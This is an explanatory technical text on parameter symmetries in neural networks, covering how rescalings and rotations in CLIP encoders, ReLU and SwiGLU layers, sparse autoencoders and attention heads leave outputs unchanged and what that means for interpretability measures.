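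A general linear map fitted the images even better but worked worse on the texts. The algebra partly predicts this. If the image vectors change by $A$, the text vectors change by $A^{-\top}$, and the two matrices are equal only when $A$ is a rotation or reflection.

Before fitting, Gupta and colleagues subtracted each model's average image vector from its image vectors, and did the same for the text vectors. Models with exactly equal scores wouldn't need this correction, so the scores agree only approximately. The correction made little difference to which class a photograph matched.

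When two models' predictions agree only approximately, their vectors need not be related by a rotation, or even linearly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs pairs of classifiers whose predicted probabilities become arbitrarily close while their vectors stay far from any linear relation. When a classifier is nearly certain of the right label, almost any arrangement of the other labels' vectors gives nearly the same probabilities. The paper also reports dissimilar vectors in real image classifiers with similar accuracy. The rotation between CLIP models is therefore an empirical finding that good performance alone would not have implied.

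Zhao and Li found the same relation in two pairs of CLIP models, one with different training data and one with different architectures. They used 64 photographs from each of 49 classes and reduced the vectors to 32 coordinates. Classifiers trained on one model's coordinates scored only 0.28 on the other's, but fitting a single rotation raised the score to 0.92. The interaction spectra had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98, though any two steadily decreasing sequences tend to correlate strongly.

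Fitting a rotation requires a second model as a reference, but whitening should make two models comparable without one. Zhao and Li measured how well the coordinates matched after whitening. The match rose from 0.72 to 0.77 for the models with the same architecture, and from 0.62 to 0.84 for those with different architectures. Both scores after whitening are well below the perfect match in their simulations.

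### Whether the whitened coordinates are concepts

Zhao and Li describe the whitened CLIP coordinates as interpretable concept axes. The first separates animals from flowers and fruit, the second picks out vehicles, the third separates plants from household objects, and the fifth picks out food. Zhao and Li also predicted labels from the first six coordinates. For distinguishing natural from man-made things, $R^2$ was 0.90 with the whitened coordinates and 0.48 with the leading principal components of the unwhitened vectors. For distinguishing animate things from everything else, the values were 0.92 and 0.88, respectively.

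These $R^2$ values only measure whether the six coordinates together contain the distinction, because rotating the coordinates among themselves would leave $R^2$ unchanged. Better evidence about individual coordinates is that the signal for animate things was concentrated in one whitened coordinate but spread over several principal components.

In the example with the dogs and the car, whitening gives the following image coordinates for both the original and the altered vectors.

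| Image | First whitened coordinate | Second whitened coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a sofa | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| Car on a road | 0.63 | −1.26 |
| Dog in a field | 1.58 | 0 |

Everyone who whitens this model will get these numbers, apart from the signs. But the first coordinate is a mixture that weights "animal" twice as heavily as "outdoors", and the second is also a mixture. The whitened coordinates depend on how common each kind of photograph is, even if the encoders stay the same. If there were no photographs of dogs in fields, and dogs on sofas were twice as common as cars, the coordinates would be exactly "animal" and "outdoors", up to scale. If cars and dogs on sofas were instead equally common, the singular values would be equal and whitening would not determine any axes.

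This matters for the CLIP result because Zhao and Li chose classes that span animals, vehicles, plants and household objects. It is not very surprising that the strongest coordinates separate those groups. The same model would probably have produced quite different axes from photographs of faces or medical scans.

Other researchers don't expect singular directions to match concepts. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) start from the singular value decomposition, then rotate the axes so that each image has a few large coordinates and many near zero. They prove that this recovers the underlying concepts if the concepts vary independently and take extreme values often enough. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) starts from whitened word vectors and looks for statistically independent axes. These axes had clearer meanings than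 the principal components and were largely the same across languages. Both methods use information that average products of pairs of coordinates don't contain. In the example, a preference for zeros would favour the original coordinates, which have two zeros among the three images, over the whitened ones, which have one.

The vectors may sometimes contain little information for choosing axes. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) cites evidence that models trained by matching pairs produce roughly Gaussian vectors, and shows that a closely related loss encourages equal variance in every direction. A Gaussian distribution with equal variances looks the same after any rotation, so no rule could find preferred axes in it. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, however, reports strong evidence of preferred directions in CLIP's vectors for ordinary photographs, and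 none for images of random noise.

Even a well-determined axis has no label. As *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) points out, attaching a precise label to a learned direction is a separate step. The SpLiCE method avoids this step by building each CLIP vector from the vectors of a few dictionary words, but it loses some of the information in the vector.

An axis can have a good label even if the classifier doesn't rely on it, so testing for reliance requires an intervention, such as removing the axis and measuring what changes. Zhao and colleagues used a data set of photographs whose backgrounds were misleading clues to the correct class. When they removed the axes that represented backgrounds, accuracy rose by 22.6% on the group of images that the classifier had handled worst.

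## Neurons, gated layers and dictionary features: activation size against outgoing weight

CLIP takes a plain inner product of its two encoders' outputs, so any invertible matrix can mix the coordinates of one output if the other is adjusted to compensate. In an ordinary neural network, the nonlinear function between layers of weights usually acts on each coordinate separately. This rules out most mixing but often still allows each coordinate to be rescaled. The size of a neuron's activation is then partly arbitrary, even though researchers often use it to decide which neurons matter.

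### A tenfold activation with the same output

An artificial neuron, or unit, multiplies its inputs by incoming weights, adds a bias and applies an activation function. The result is the unit's activation, and its outgoing weights determine how much this adds to each unit of the next layer. A common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any $c>0$,

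$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by $c$ therefore makes the activation $c$ times as large for every input, and dividing the outgoing weights by $c$ cancels the change. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) calls this neuron-wise rescaling. The table shows it for a unit with two inputs and $c=10$.

| | Original unit | Rescaled unit |
|---|---|---|
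| Incoming weights | 0.4, −0.2 | 4, −2 |
| Bias | 0.1 | 1 |
| Outgoing weights | 2, −5 | 0.2, −0.5 |
| Activation for input (1, 1) | 0.3 | 3 |
| Contribution to the next layer for (1, 1) | 0.6, −1.5 | 0.6, −1.5 |
| Activation for input (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 such constants, and swapping two units together with all their weights also leaves the network's output unchanged. The constants can't be negative. With $c=-10$, the activation would be 0 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for (0, 1), and no outgoing weight could restore the original output.

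Other activation functions allow other constants. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that powers such as $z^3$ allow any nonzero constant, while $\tanh$ allows only a change of sign. For $z^3$, the outgoing weights must be divided by $c^3$. The simulated neurons in the wiring-diagram models had a free scale despite their $\tanh$ response, but only because the height of that response was a learned parameter. Here the function is fixed and levels off at 1, so no unit can have an activation of 3.

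Besides rescaling and reordering units, other weight changes can sometimes preserve a ReLU layer's output. Suppose three units have equal outgoing weights, and their weighted inputs always add up to zero. Flipping the signs of all their incoming weights and biases then leaves the output unchanged. If the weighted inputs are 3, −1 and −2, the activations are 3, 0 and 0 before the flip and 0, 1 and 2 after it, and both sets add up to 3. Trained networks are unlikely to contain such exact coincidences, but Shahverdi and colleagues describe the full identifiability of ReLU networks as a well-known open problem. For $\tanh$, mathematicians have proved that sign flips and reordering are the only changes that preserve the output, as long as no unit is unused or a duplicate of another.

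### Which matrices of a gated layer can trade scale

Many language models, including those built like Meta's Llama, use a gated layer called SwiGLU instead of plain ReLU units. It has three weight matrices, called gate, up and down. Write $g_j$, $u_j$ and $d_j$ for the weights that belong to channel $j$. The layer turns an input vector $x$ into

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SiLU}(x\cdot g_j)\,(x\cdot u_j)\,d_j,\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z\,s(z),\qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

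Multiplying a channel's up weights $u_j$ by a nonzero constant $c$ and dividing its down weights $d_j$ by $c$ leaves the output unchanged, because $(x\cdot c\,u_j)(d_j/c)$ equals $(x\cdot u_j)\,d_j$. Li and Shen (2026) note in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that $c$ can be negative here, so even the sign of the channel's activation, which is the product of its gate and up terms, is arbitrary.

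The gate's input cannot be rescaled in this way. If multiplying the input by $c$ multiplied the output by some constant $k$ for every $z$, then $cz\,s(cz)=kz\,s(z)$, and dividing by $z$ would give $c\,s(cz)=k\,s(z)$. As $z$ approaches zero, both values of $s$ approach one half, so $k=c$. But then $s(cz)=s(z)$ for every $z$, which is true only for $c=1$. For example, doubling the gate's input from 1 to 2 raises its output from 0.73 to 1.76, a factor of 2.4, while doubling it from −1 to −2 changes the output from −0.27 to −0.24, a factor of 0.9, so no single outgoing weight can compensate for both changes.

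A product of three factors normally has two free scaling constants, and this one would too if the gate used ReLU, but with SiLU it has only one. By the same argument, a unit without a separate gate has no free scale if its activation function is SiLU or the similar function GELU.

### Gains of normalisation layers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, rescale the vector that enters each layer. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate $k$ by a learned gain $\gamma_k$. The next matrix multiplies that coordinate by weights $W_{km}$, so only the products $\gamma_kW_{km}$ affect the output. A gain of 2 followed by a weight of 0.3 has the same effect as a gain of 0.5 followed by a weight of 1.2. A large gain is therefore not evidence that a coordinate matters.

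If several matrices use the same normalised vector, they must all compensate for a change in the gain. In a SwiGLU layer, these are the gate and up matrices. The gate weights can be rescaled to offset a change in the gain before them, because this leaves the input to the gate's activation function unchanged. The matrices after them can't offset a rescaling of the gate weights.

Li and Shen remove this freedom by multiplying each gain into the weights that follow and then setting the gain to one. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates and adds a learned bias. Li and Shen move that bias into the bias of the next layer.

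Weights that come before a normalisation layer can sometimes be rescaled without changing any other weights to compensate. Zhao and colleagues give the example of batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's weighted input over a batch of examples. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 has no effect on the result, because the standardisation divides by 10 again. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by a single number, so it removes only a common scale. A transformer adds the output of each layer to a running vector, the *residual stream*. The overall size of this vector is also arbitrary, because multiplying the word embeddings and every layer's output by the same positive constant leaves each normalised vector the same (apart from the effect of a tiny number that software adds to avoid dividing by zero).

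### Importance scores

Most simple measures of a unit's importance change with $c$. The next table lists the effect of $c=10$ on a ReLU unit.

| Measure | Effect of $c=10$ |
|---|---|
| Activation | 10 times as large |
| Variance of the activation | 100 times as large |
| Size of the incoming weights | 10 times as large |
| Size of the outgoing weights | One tenth |
| Whether the activation is zero | None |
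| Order of inputs by the unit's activation | None |
| Size of incoming weights times size of outgoing weights | None |
| Activation times outgoing weights | None |

Researchers often interpret a unit by collecting the inputs that activate it most. Multiplying the unit's activations by a positive constant doesn't change this list, because their order stays the same. For a SwiGLU channel, a negative constant swaps the most positive activations with the most negative ones, so it makes sense to look at both ends. But a list of the most active units for a given input can change, because each unit has its own constant.

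Magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero, has the same problem. With a threshold of 1, it would delete the incoming weights of the original unit in the first table and the outgoing weights of the rescaled one. If the biases stay, the original unit would then add a constant to the next layer, and the rescaled unit would add nothing.

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, derives a score without this defect. Replacing a unit's activation $a$ by its average $\bar a$ changes the next layer's input by $(\bar a-a)\,v$, where $v$ is the vector of outgoing weights. The average squared size of this change is

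$$\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\|v\|^2.$$

Rescaling multiplies the variance by $c^2$ and divides $\|v\|^2$ by $c^2$, so the score stays the same.

Asiaee tested the score on two image classifiers. In the last hidden layer, Asiaee multiplied each unit's activation by a random constant between 0.01 and 100 and divided its outgoing weights by the same constant. Each scoring method chose the half of the units it ranked best, before and after the rescaling. The table gives the number of units chosen both times divided by the number chosen at least once. Two random halves would give a ratio of about one third.

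| Score | Network with 256 units | Network with 64 units |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activation | 0.346 | 0.374 |
| Magnitude | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| Variance times squared outgoing weights | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Random choice | 0.333 | 0.356 |

For the variance score in the larger layer, an overlap of 0.346 means that the two halves shared about 66 of their 128 units, compared with 64 expected by chance. With milder constants, between 0.1 and 10, the overlap for variance and magnitude was still below 0.4.

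The two scores differed much less on the trained networks before the artificial rescaling. Asiaee pruned the larger layer to half its units, swapped some of the remaining activations for those from another input, and checked whether the pruned network still chose the same class as the full one. It did in 67.5% of cases with the invariant score and 66.6% with the variance score, a gap of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 13.1 after the strongest rescaling. Training probably keeps the units of a layer on similar scales, much as it balanced users against items in the recommenders. A variance ranking may therefore be adequate for a freshly trained network, but it needs checking if anyone has rescaled the weights since.

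Asiaee's score is also limited in deeper networks because a unit's outgoing weights are the incoming weights of the next layer's units, and those units have free constants of their own. If unit A connects only to unit P and unit B only to unit Q, multiplying P's incoming weights by 10 makes A's score 100 times as large and leaves B's unchanged. The experiment avoided this problem because it scored units in the last hidden layer, whose outgoing weights lead directly to the class scores. For earlier layers, it is safer to replace the unit by its average and measure the change in the network's final output.

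If two units are duplicates, with the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights is identifiable. Outgoing weights of 3 and 1 give the same output as 2 and 2, or 4 and 0, so a score for either unit alone means little.

Even with a fixed scale, activation size doesn't measure importance. A GELU unit with an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 0.01 adds 0.03 to the next layer, while one with an activation of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 1 adds 0.5.

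### Gradient rankings in a language model

Some pruning methods rank components by the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights. When a rescaling leaves the model's output unchanged, each gradient changes by the inverse of the factor applied to its weights. For example, multiplying the up weights of a SwiGLU channel by 10 and dividing its down weights by 10 doesn't change the output. A step of a given size then changes the up weights by a tenth as much in relative terms, so their gradient is a tenth as large, while the gradient for the down weights is 10 times as large.

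In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rescaled the channels in three layers of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Each was a SwiGLU layer with 5,632 channels, and Kim ranked the channels by gradient size before and after rescaling them by constants between 0.125 and 10. The model's predicted next words never changed, but in the median layer only about 35% of the top 128 channels stayed in the top 128. About 83 of the 128 were therefore replaced, although the overlap was still well above the 2% expected by chance. Kim also proves that suitable constants can produce any ranking if no channel's gradients are zero.

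Kim's main remedy is to rescale each channel so that its up and down weights have the same size. After this rescaling, the rankings from the two versions of TinyLlama agreed completely. Multiplying the size of each gradient by the size of the corresponding weights also cancels the constant, and requires no change to the model.

How much this matters in practice depends on how unbalanced real models are. In eight public models, Kim found that constants between 0.84 and 1.08 balanced the paired matrices inside attention heads, so the tested range was far more extreme than anything training had produced there. Kim gives no such figures for SwiGLU channels. People also rescale models on purpose. Kim notes that compression software, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits, often evens out the scales of neighbouring layers first. Anyone who then prunes by gradient size gets a ranking that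 partly reflects this rescaling.

Rescaled networks also stop being equivalent once training resumes. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that rescaling a ReLU unit changes the relative speeds at which its incoming and outgoing weights learn. For $c=10$, the gradient in the incoming weights is a tenth as large while the weights are 10 times as large, so under plain gradient descent their relative change per step is 100 times smaller, and that of the outgoing weights is 100 times larger. Since the incoming weights determine which inputs activate the unit, those inputs change slowly when the incoming weights are large.

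*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind in a 48-layer SwiGLU model with 63.3 million parameters. With the up and down weights rescaled, ordinary training and the paper's alternative method differed by 34.78 points of perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the result comes from one run per setting.

### Averaging separately trained networks

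Differences in scale can make two networks look less alike than they are. Suppose a unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and 1 in one network, and 10 and 0.1 in another. Both units compute the same function. Averaging their weights gives 5.5 and 0.55, whose product is about 3, so the averaged unit's output is about three times as large as it should be.

Li and Shen used averages to compare separately trained transformers. If two networks differ only by free transformations, then undoing those transformations should make every weighted average of their weights work as well as the originals. The method has three steps:

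1. Multiply the gains of the normalisation layers into the weights that follow.
2. Rotate and rescale the residual stream of one model to match the other's, and pair up their attention heads and the channels of their other layers.
3. Adjust the remaining transformations of both models by gradient descent, so that the averages between them have a low loss.

None of these steps changes the predictions of either original model. For language models with 160 million parameters, the averages had almost the same loss as the originals, and for those with billions of parameters, the loss rose only slightly. For ViT-L, an image classifier, accuracy on ImageNet stayed above 69% for every average.

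Much of the apparent distance between such models therefore comes from free transformations. The result doesn't show how much comes from scale and order alone, because the method also uses rotations and whole matrices inside the attention heads. It is also only indirect evidence that paired channels have the same function. The last step searches for transformations that make the averages perform well, and an average could perform well even if some pairs respond to different inputs. Comparing the activations of paired channels on the same inputs would directly test whether they match.

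### Strengths and directions in a sparse autoencoder

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for better components with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of *features*:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j.$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_j$ and a strength $f_j(x)\ge0$ that depends on the input. The directions form a *dictionary*, which usually has many more directions than $x$ has coordinates. Training is supposed to find a dictionary for which each input has only a few nonzero strengths.

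Because a count of nonzero strengths has no useful gradient, the classic method penalises their sum instead. This *L1 penalty* gives the loss

$$\Big\|x-b-\sum_jf_j(x)\,d_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_jf_j(x).$$

This penalty contains only one of the two factors, the strengths, just as the penalty in the wiring-diagram models can contain only the connection weights. Shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions in proportion therefore lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The table shows this for a feature that contributes a vector of length 4.

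| Length of direction | Strength | Penalty on strength | Penalty on strength times length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $4\lambda$ | $4\lambda$ |
| 10 | 0.4 | $0.4\lambda$ | $4\lambda$ |
| 100 | 0.04 | $0.04\lambda$ | $4\lambda$ |

With long enough directions, the penalty on strengths alone no longer discourages the use of many features at once.

Requiring every direction to have length 1 removes the loophole, because only the first row remains. Penalising $f_j\|d_j\|$ instead also removes it, because all three rows then have the same penalty. The two remedies have equally good solutions, because rescaling can turn any dictionary of the second kind into one with unit-length directions without changing its reconstruction or penalty. But the weighted penalty doesn't fix the scale, so the strengths need normalising before comparison.

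*Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) describes the scale ambiguity of the L1 penalty in work on small patches of photographs, and avoids it by giving every direction unit length. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains the same problem for language models and uses the same rule. The rule is still common. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) adopts it for a theoretical analysis, and the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) presents it as one option alongside designs that take the lengths into account. The same choice arises for *transcoders*, which use a weighted sum of directions to predict a layer's output from its input.

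Some sparse autoencoders have no L1 penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths for each input. Rescaling a single feature can change which features are kept, so the only free choice of scale is one constant shared by all features.

Unit-length directions don't make strengths fully comparable between dictionaries. If one team divides all activation vectors by 10 before training and another doesn't, their strengths will differ by about a factor of 10. The survey therefore recommends recording how the inputs were normalised, along with the lengths of the directions. It also notes that a strength of 1 can be a larger intervention in one dictionary than in another.

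The L1 penalty also makes the strengths too small, an effect called *shrinkage*. For one feature with unit length and a true strength of $t$, training minimises $(t-f)^2+\lambda f$, and the best value is $f=t-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=1$, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.5 and a true strength of 10 becomes 9.5. No single scale factor can correct both, because shrinkage subtracts the same amount from each. Methods can reduce this error by computing separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is.

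### Two dictionaries from the same activations

Fixing the scale doesn't guarantee that two dictionaries trained on the same activations contain the same features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that, even with unit-length directions, the L1 loss can favour adding directions that are combinations of existing ones.

Suppose that one direction stands for French text and a perpendicular one for legal text. A French contract has the activation $(1,1)$, so each feature has a strength of 1 and the total penalty is $2\lambda$. A third direction halfway between the two can represent the same vector with a single strength of $\sqrt2$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. Adding the third direction therefore lowers the loss whenever French and legal text occur together, even though the first two directions can already express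 everything it can.

A dictionary limited to two features would probably contain "French" and "legal". One that allows three could add "French legal text", and its "French" feature would then be inactive on French contracts. Both dictionaries satisfy the same normalisation rule and reconstruct the activations equally well, but their "French" features activate on different inputs.

The survey lists correlated inputs as another cause of ambiguity, and they also caused it for the gates in time-series models. If all the French text in the data were in contracts and all the contracts were in French, the combined direction would be enough. The survey also mentions errors in computing the strengths. A sparse autoencoder estimates them in one step, which may miss the best combination even when the directions are right.

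As with the other models, researchers can check for these ambiguities by repeating the training with different random seeds and dictionary sizes, then pairing each feature with its closest counterpart in the other runs. They should compare both the features' directions and their strengths on the same inputs, because two features can point the same way but be active on different texts. Even a feature that appears in every run may be a mixture like "French legal text", because such a mixture lowers the penalty each time.

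## Attention heads: what queries and keys do not reveal

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and use attention layers to move information between them. Each layer has several *heads*. At position $m$, a head receives a normalised copy of the residual stream, a vector $x_m$ with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. It multiplies this vector by three matrices to get a query $W_Qx_m$, a key $W_Kx_m$ and a value $W_Vx_m$, which have only $d$ coordinates each, often 128. The score for the query at position $m$ and the key at position $n$ is

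$$s_{mn}=\frac{(W_Qx_m)\cdot(W_Kx_n)}{\sqrt d}.$$

The softmax function turns each query's scores into positive weights $p_{mn}$ that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average the values, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts the average into a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream.

### Two products in every head

Substituting the definitions gives

$$s_{mn}=\frac{x_m^\top\,(W_Q^\top W_K)\,x_n}{\sqrt d},\qquad \text{output}_m=(W_OW_V)\sum_n p_{mn}\,x_n.$$

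The query and key matrices appear only in the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, and the value and output matrices only in $W_OW_V$. Each product therefore hides an invertible matrix, as the score of two paired encoders did. For any invertible $A$ and $B$, the head computes the same function after the changes

$$W_Q\to AW_Q,\quad W_K\to A^{-\top}W_K,\quad W_V\to BW_V,\quad W_O\to W_OB^{-1}.$$

When $d=128$, $A$ and $B$ each have 16,384 free entries. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) compares this redundancy to the one in the equations of particle physics.

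The table shows two heads with $d=2$. Head 2 comes from head 1 by the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-2&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-\top}=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query of "it" | (1, 2) | (−1, 4) |
| Query of "slept" | (3, 1) | (2, −3) |
| Key of "cat" | (2, 0) | (6, 2) |
| Key of "the" | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Key of "mat" | (1, 1) | (5, 2) |
| Scores of "it" with "cat", "the", "mat" | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 |
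| Scores of "slept" with "cat", "the", "mat" | 6, 1, 4 | 6, 1, 4 |

The scores omit the division by $\sqrt d$. The two queries point in similar directions in head 1 (cosine 0.71) and in almost opposite directions in head 2 (cosine −0.94). The keys of "cat" and "the" are perpendicular in head 1 and nearly parallel in head 2. Someone who compared the queries and keys directly would probably conclude that the heads have nothing in common.

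Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, count more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters, which matches $2\times64^2$ for each of its 144 heads. This redundancy is only about 1% of the parameters, but it makes every coordinate of every query arbitrary.

They also prove that the only other freedom in a standard attention layer is the order of its heads, if its matrices have full rank and some further conditions hold. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a similar theorem, which requires all the heads of a layer to have different query-key products. Two heads with the same product would give the same attention weights to every text, so only the sum of their value-output products would be identifiable.

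### Rotary position encoding

The scores above ignore word order. Many current language models include it through *rotary position encoding*, or RoPE, which splits the coordinates of each query and key into $d/2$ pairs. At position $m$, it rotates pair $i$ by the angle $m\varphi_i$, with a different speed $\varphi_i$ for each pair. If $R_m$ is the matrix of all these rotations, the inner product of a rotated query and a rotated key is

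$$(R_mq)^\top(R_nk)=q^\top R_{t}\,k,\qquad t=n-m,$$

so the score depends on the distance between the tokens.

This breaks the equivalence of the two heads in the example. Suppose the distance between "it" and "cat" gives a rotation of 90°. In head 1, the key (2, 0) becomes (0, 2), and its score with the query (1, 2) is 4. In head 2, the key (6, 2) becomes (−2, 6), and its score with the query (−1, 4) is 26.

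To find the changes that still work, multiply the queries by $A$ and the keys by some matrix $B$. The scores at distance $t$ stay the same if $A^\top R_tB=R_t$, which means

$$B=R_t^{-1}A^{-\top}R_t.$$

But $B$ is a fixed matrix, so the expressions for $t=1$ and $t=2$ must be equal. Since $R_2=R_1R_1$, this gives $R_1A^{-\top}=A^{-\top}R_1$. So $A^{-\top}$ commutes with the rotation, and $B=A^{-\top}$ as before. $A$ therefore commutes with the rotation too.

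For a single pair, the rotation by $\varphi$ is $\cos\varphi\,I+\sin\varphi\,J$, where $J$ is a quarter turn. Every matrix commutes with $I$, so $A$ only needs to commute with $J$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}p&q\\r&s\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}q&-p\\s&-r\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}p&q\\r&s\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-r&-s\\p&q\end{pmatrix}.$$

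These are equal when $s=p$ and $r=-q$, which leaves

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}a&-b\\b&a\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix turns the pair by a fixed angle and multiplies its length by $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The keys turn by the same angle, and their length is divided by the same factor. Different pairs can't mix, because they rotate at different speeds. Each of the 64 pairs has two free numbers, so the query-key freedom of a head with $d=128$ falls from 16,384 dimensions to 128.

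Wang and Wang describe the remaining freedom as one nonzero complex number per pair. This is the same result, because multiplying $u+iv$ by $a+ib$ gives $(au-bv)+i(bu+av)$, which is what the matrix does to the pair $(u,v)$. Tran and colleagues prove that no other freedom remains if all the matrices have full rank and the heads differ. They also show that the older method of adding a position vector to each input doesn't reduce the freedom. RoPE doesn't affect the value and output matrices, which keep their 16,384 free dimensions.

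With RoPE, each pair of coordinates contributes the same amount to a score in all equivalent heads. We can therefore say, for example, that a score comes mostly from the slowly rotating pairs, although the two coordinates within a pair remain arbitrary.

### Normalised queries and keys

Some models also normalise each query and key before taking their product, so that large vectors can't produce extreme scores. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes the common form, in which the head applies RMSNorm to the query and the key, with separate learned gains for each.

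Because RMSNorm divides each query by its size, multiplying $W_Q$ by 10 has no effect, even if $W_K$ stays the same. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) points out that RMSNorm's gains can't restore the information in a query's original size, because the gains are the same for every token.

$A$ must be a rotation or reflection, possibly times a constant that the division removes, because if it lengthened some queries more than others, the division would change their scores by different factors. Without RoPE, the gains enter the score only as products, one per coordinate. If these products are all equal, $A$ can be any rotation. If they all differ in size, $A$ can only change the signs and order of the coordinates, because a rotation would mix coordinates with different gains.

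If the model also uses RoPE, $A$ has to rotate each pair of coordinates separately, which is possible only if the pair's two gains are equal in size. *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) also finds one free angle per pair when it considers only rotations. The table summarises the query-key freedom for $d=128$, excluding changes to the gains themselves and scales that the division cancels.

| Design | What $A$ can do | Free dimensions |
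|---|---|---|
| Plain | Anything invertible | 16,384 |
| RoPE | Rotate and rescale each pair | 128 |
| Normalised, equal gains | Rotate all coordinates together | 8,128 |
| Normalised with RoPE, equal gains within each pair | Rotate each pair | 64 |
| Normalised with RoPE, unequal gains within each pair | Flip the signs of pairs | 0 |

The scale of each gain is also undetermined, because doubling a query gain and halving the matching key gain leaves the attention scores unchanged. With RoPE, this holds only if both coordinates of a pair are rescaled by the same constant.

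Some models divide the queries of all heads in a layer by one shared number, a design that *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) analyses. Rescaling one head's queries changes this number and therefore the scores of every head in the layer. The scores stay the same only if all the layer's query matrices are rescaled together.

### Keys shared between heads

In many models, a group of query heads shares one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. A change to the shared keys then requires the same $A$ for every query head in the group. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves this and the corresponding result for the values.

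*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) gives the example of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Each layer has 64 query heads of width 128, in eight groups that each share one key head. Sharing keys reduces the freedom to change a layer's query and key weights without changing its attention scores from 1,048,576 dimensions to 131,072. RoPE reduces this further to $8\times128=1{,}024$.

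Sharing keys within a group makes some comparisons between heads meaningful. If one head's query for a token is exactly twice that of another head in the same group, this remains true in every equivalent model. If the heads are in different groups, the relation depends on the arbitrary choice of coordinates for each group and can change between equivalent models.

### A constant added to every score

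The softmax also leaves the scores of each query undetermined up to an added constant. The weight of position $n$ is $e^{s_{mn}}$ divided by the sum of such terms over all visible positions. Adding $\delta$ to all the scores of one query multiplies every term by $e^\delta$, which cancels. Scores of 2, 2 and 3 therefore give the same weights as 12, 12 and 13. Only differences between scores of the same query affect the output. A difference of 2 means that one token receives $e^2\approx7.4$ times as much weight as the other.

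This makes some parameters useless. If a head adds a bias $b_K$ to its keys, every score of a query $q$ rises by the same amount, $q\cdot b_K/\sqrt d$, so the bias has no effect. In Morrow's training runs, the gradient of the key bias was zero up to rounding error. With RoPE, the added amount is $q^\top R_tb_K/\sqrt d$, which depends on the distance, so the key bias does have an effect. A bias on the values adds the same vector to the output at every position, because the attention weights add up to one, so only the sum of that vector and the output bias is identifiable.

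The shift can also make the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ ambiguous. Adding $uw^\top$ to it, for fixed vectors $u$ and $w$, adds $(x_m\cdot u)(w\cdot x_n)/\sqrt d$ to the score. If $w\cdot x_n$ is the same for every token, this shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount. Tran and colleagues allow for such shifts by subtracting the average of each row of the product before comparing heads. This is correct if the coordinates of every input add up to the same number, as they do after LayerNorm once its gains are part of the weights. After RMSNorm the sum generally varies between inputs, so subtracting the row averages could remove a real difference between heads.

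So whether the product is identifiable depends on the inputs as well as the architecture. In *Symmetries and Singularities*, Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that no change to the product affects the scores only through constant shifts, and they stress that researchers have to check this assumption for the inputs in question.

### What can be compared between heads

| Quantity | Same in all equivalent heads? |
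|---|---|
| Attention weights | Yes |
| Differences between the scores of one query | Yes |
| $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_OW_V$, and their singular values | Yes, apart from shifts |
| Directions in the residual stream that affect the queries | Yes |
| One coordinate of a query | No |
| Size of $W_Q$ alone | No |
| Angle between two queries | Not in general |

With RoPE, a head has a different query-key product $W_Q^\top R_tW_K$ for each distance, and each of them is invariant.

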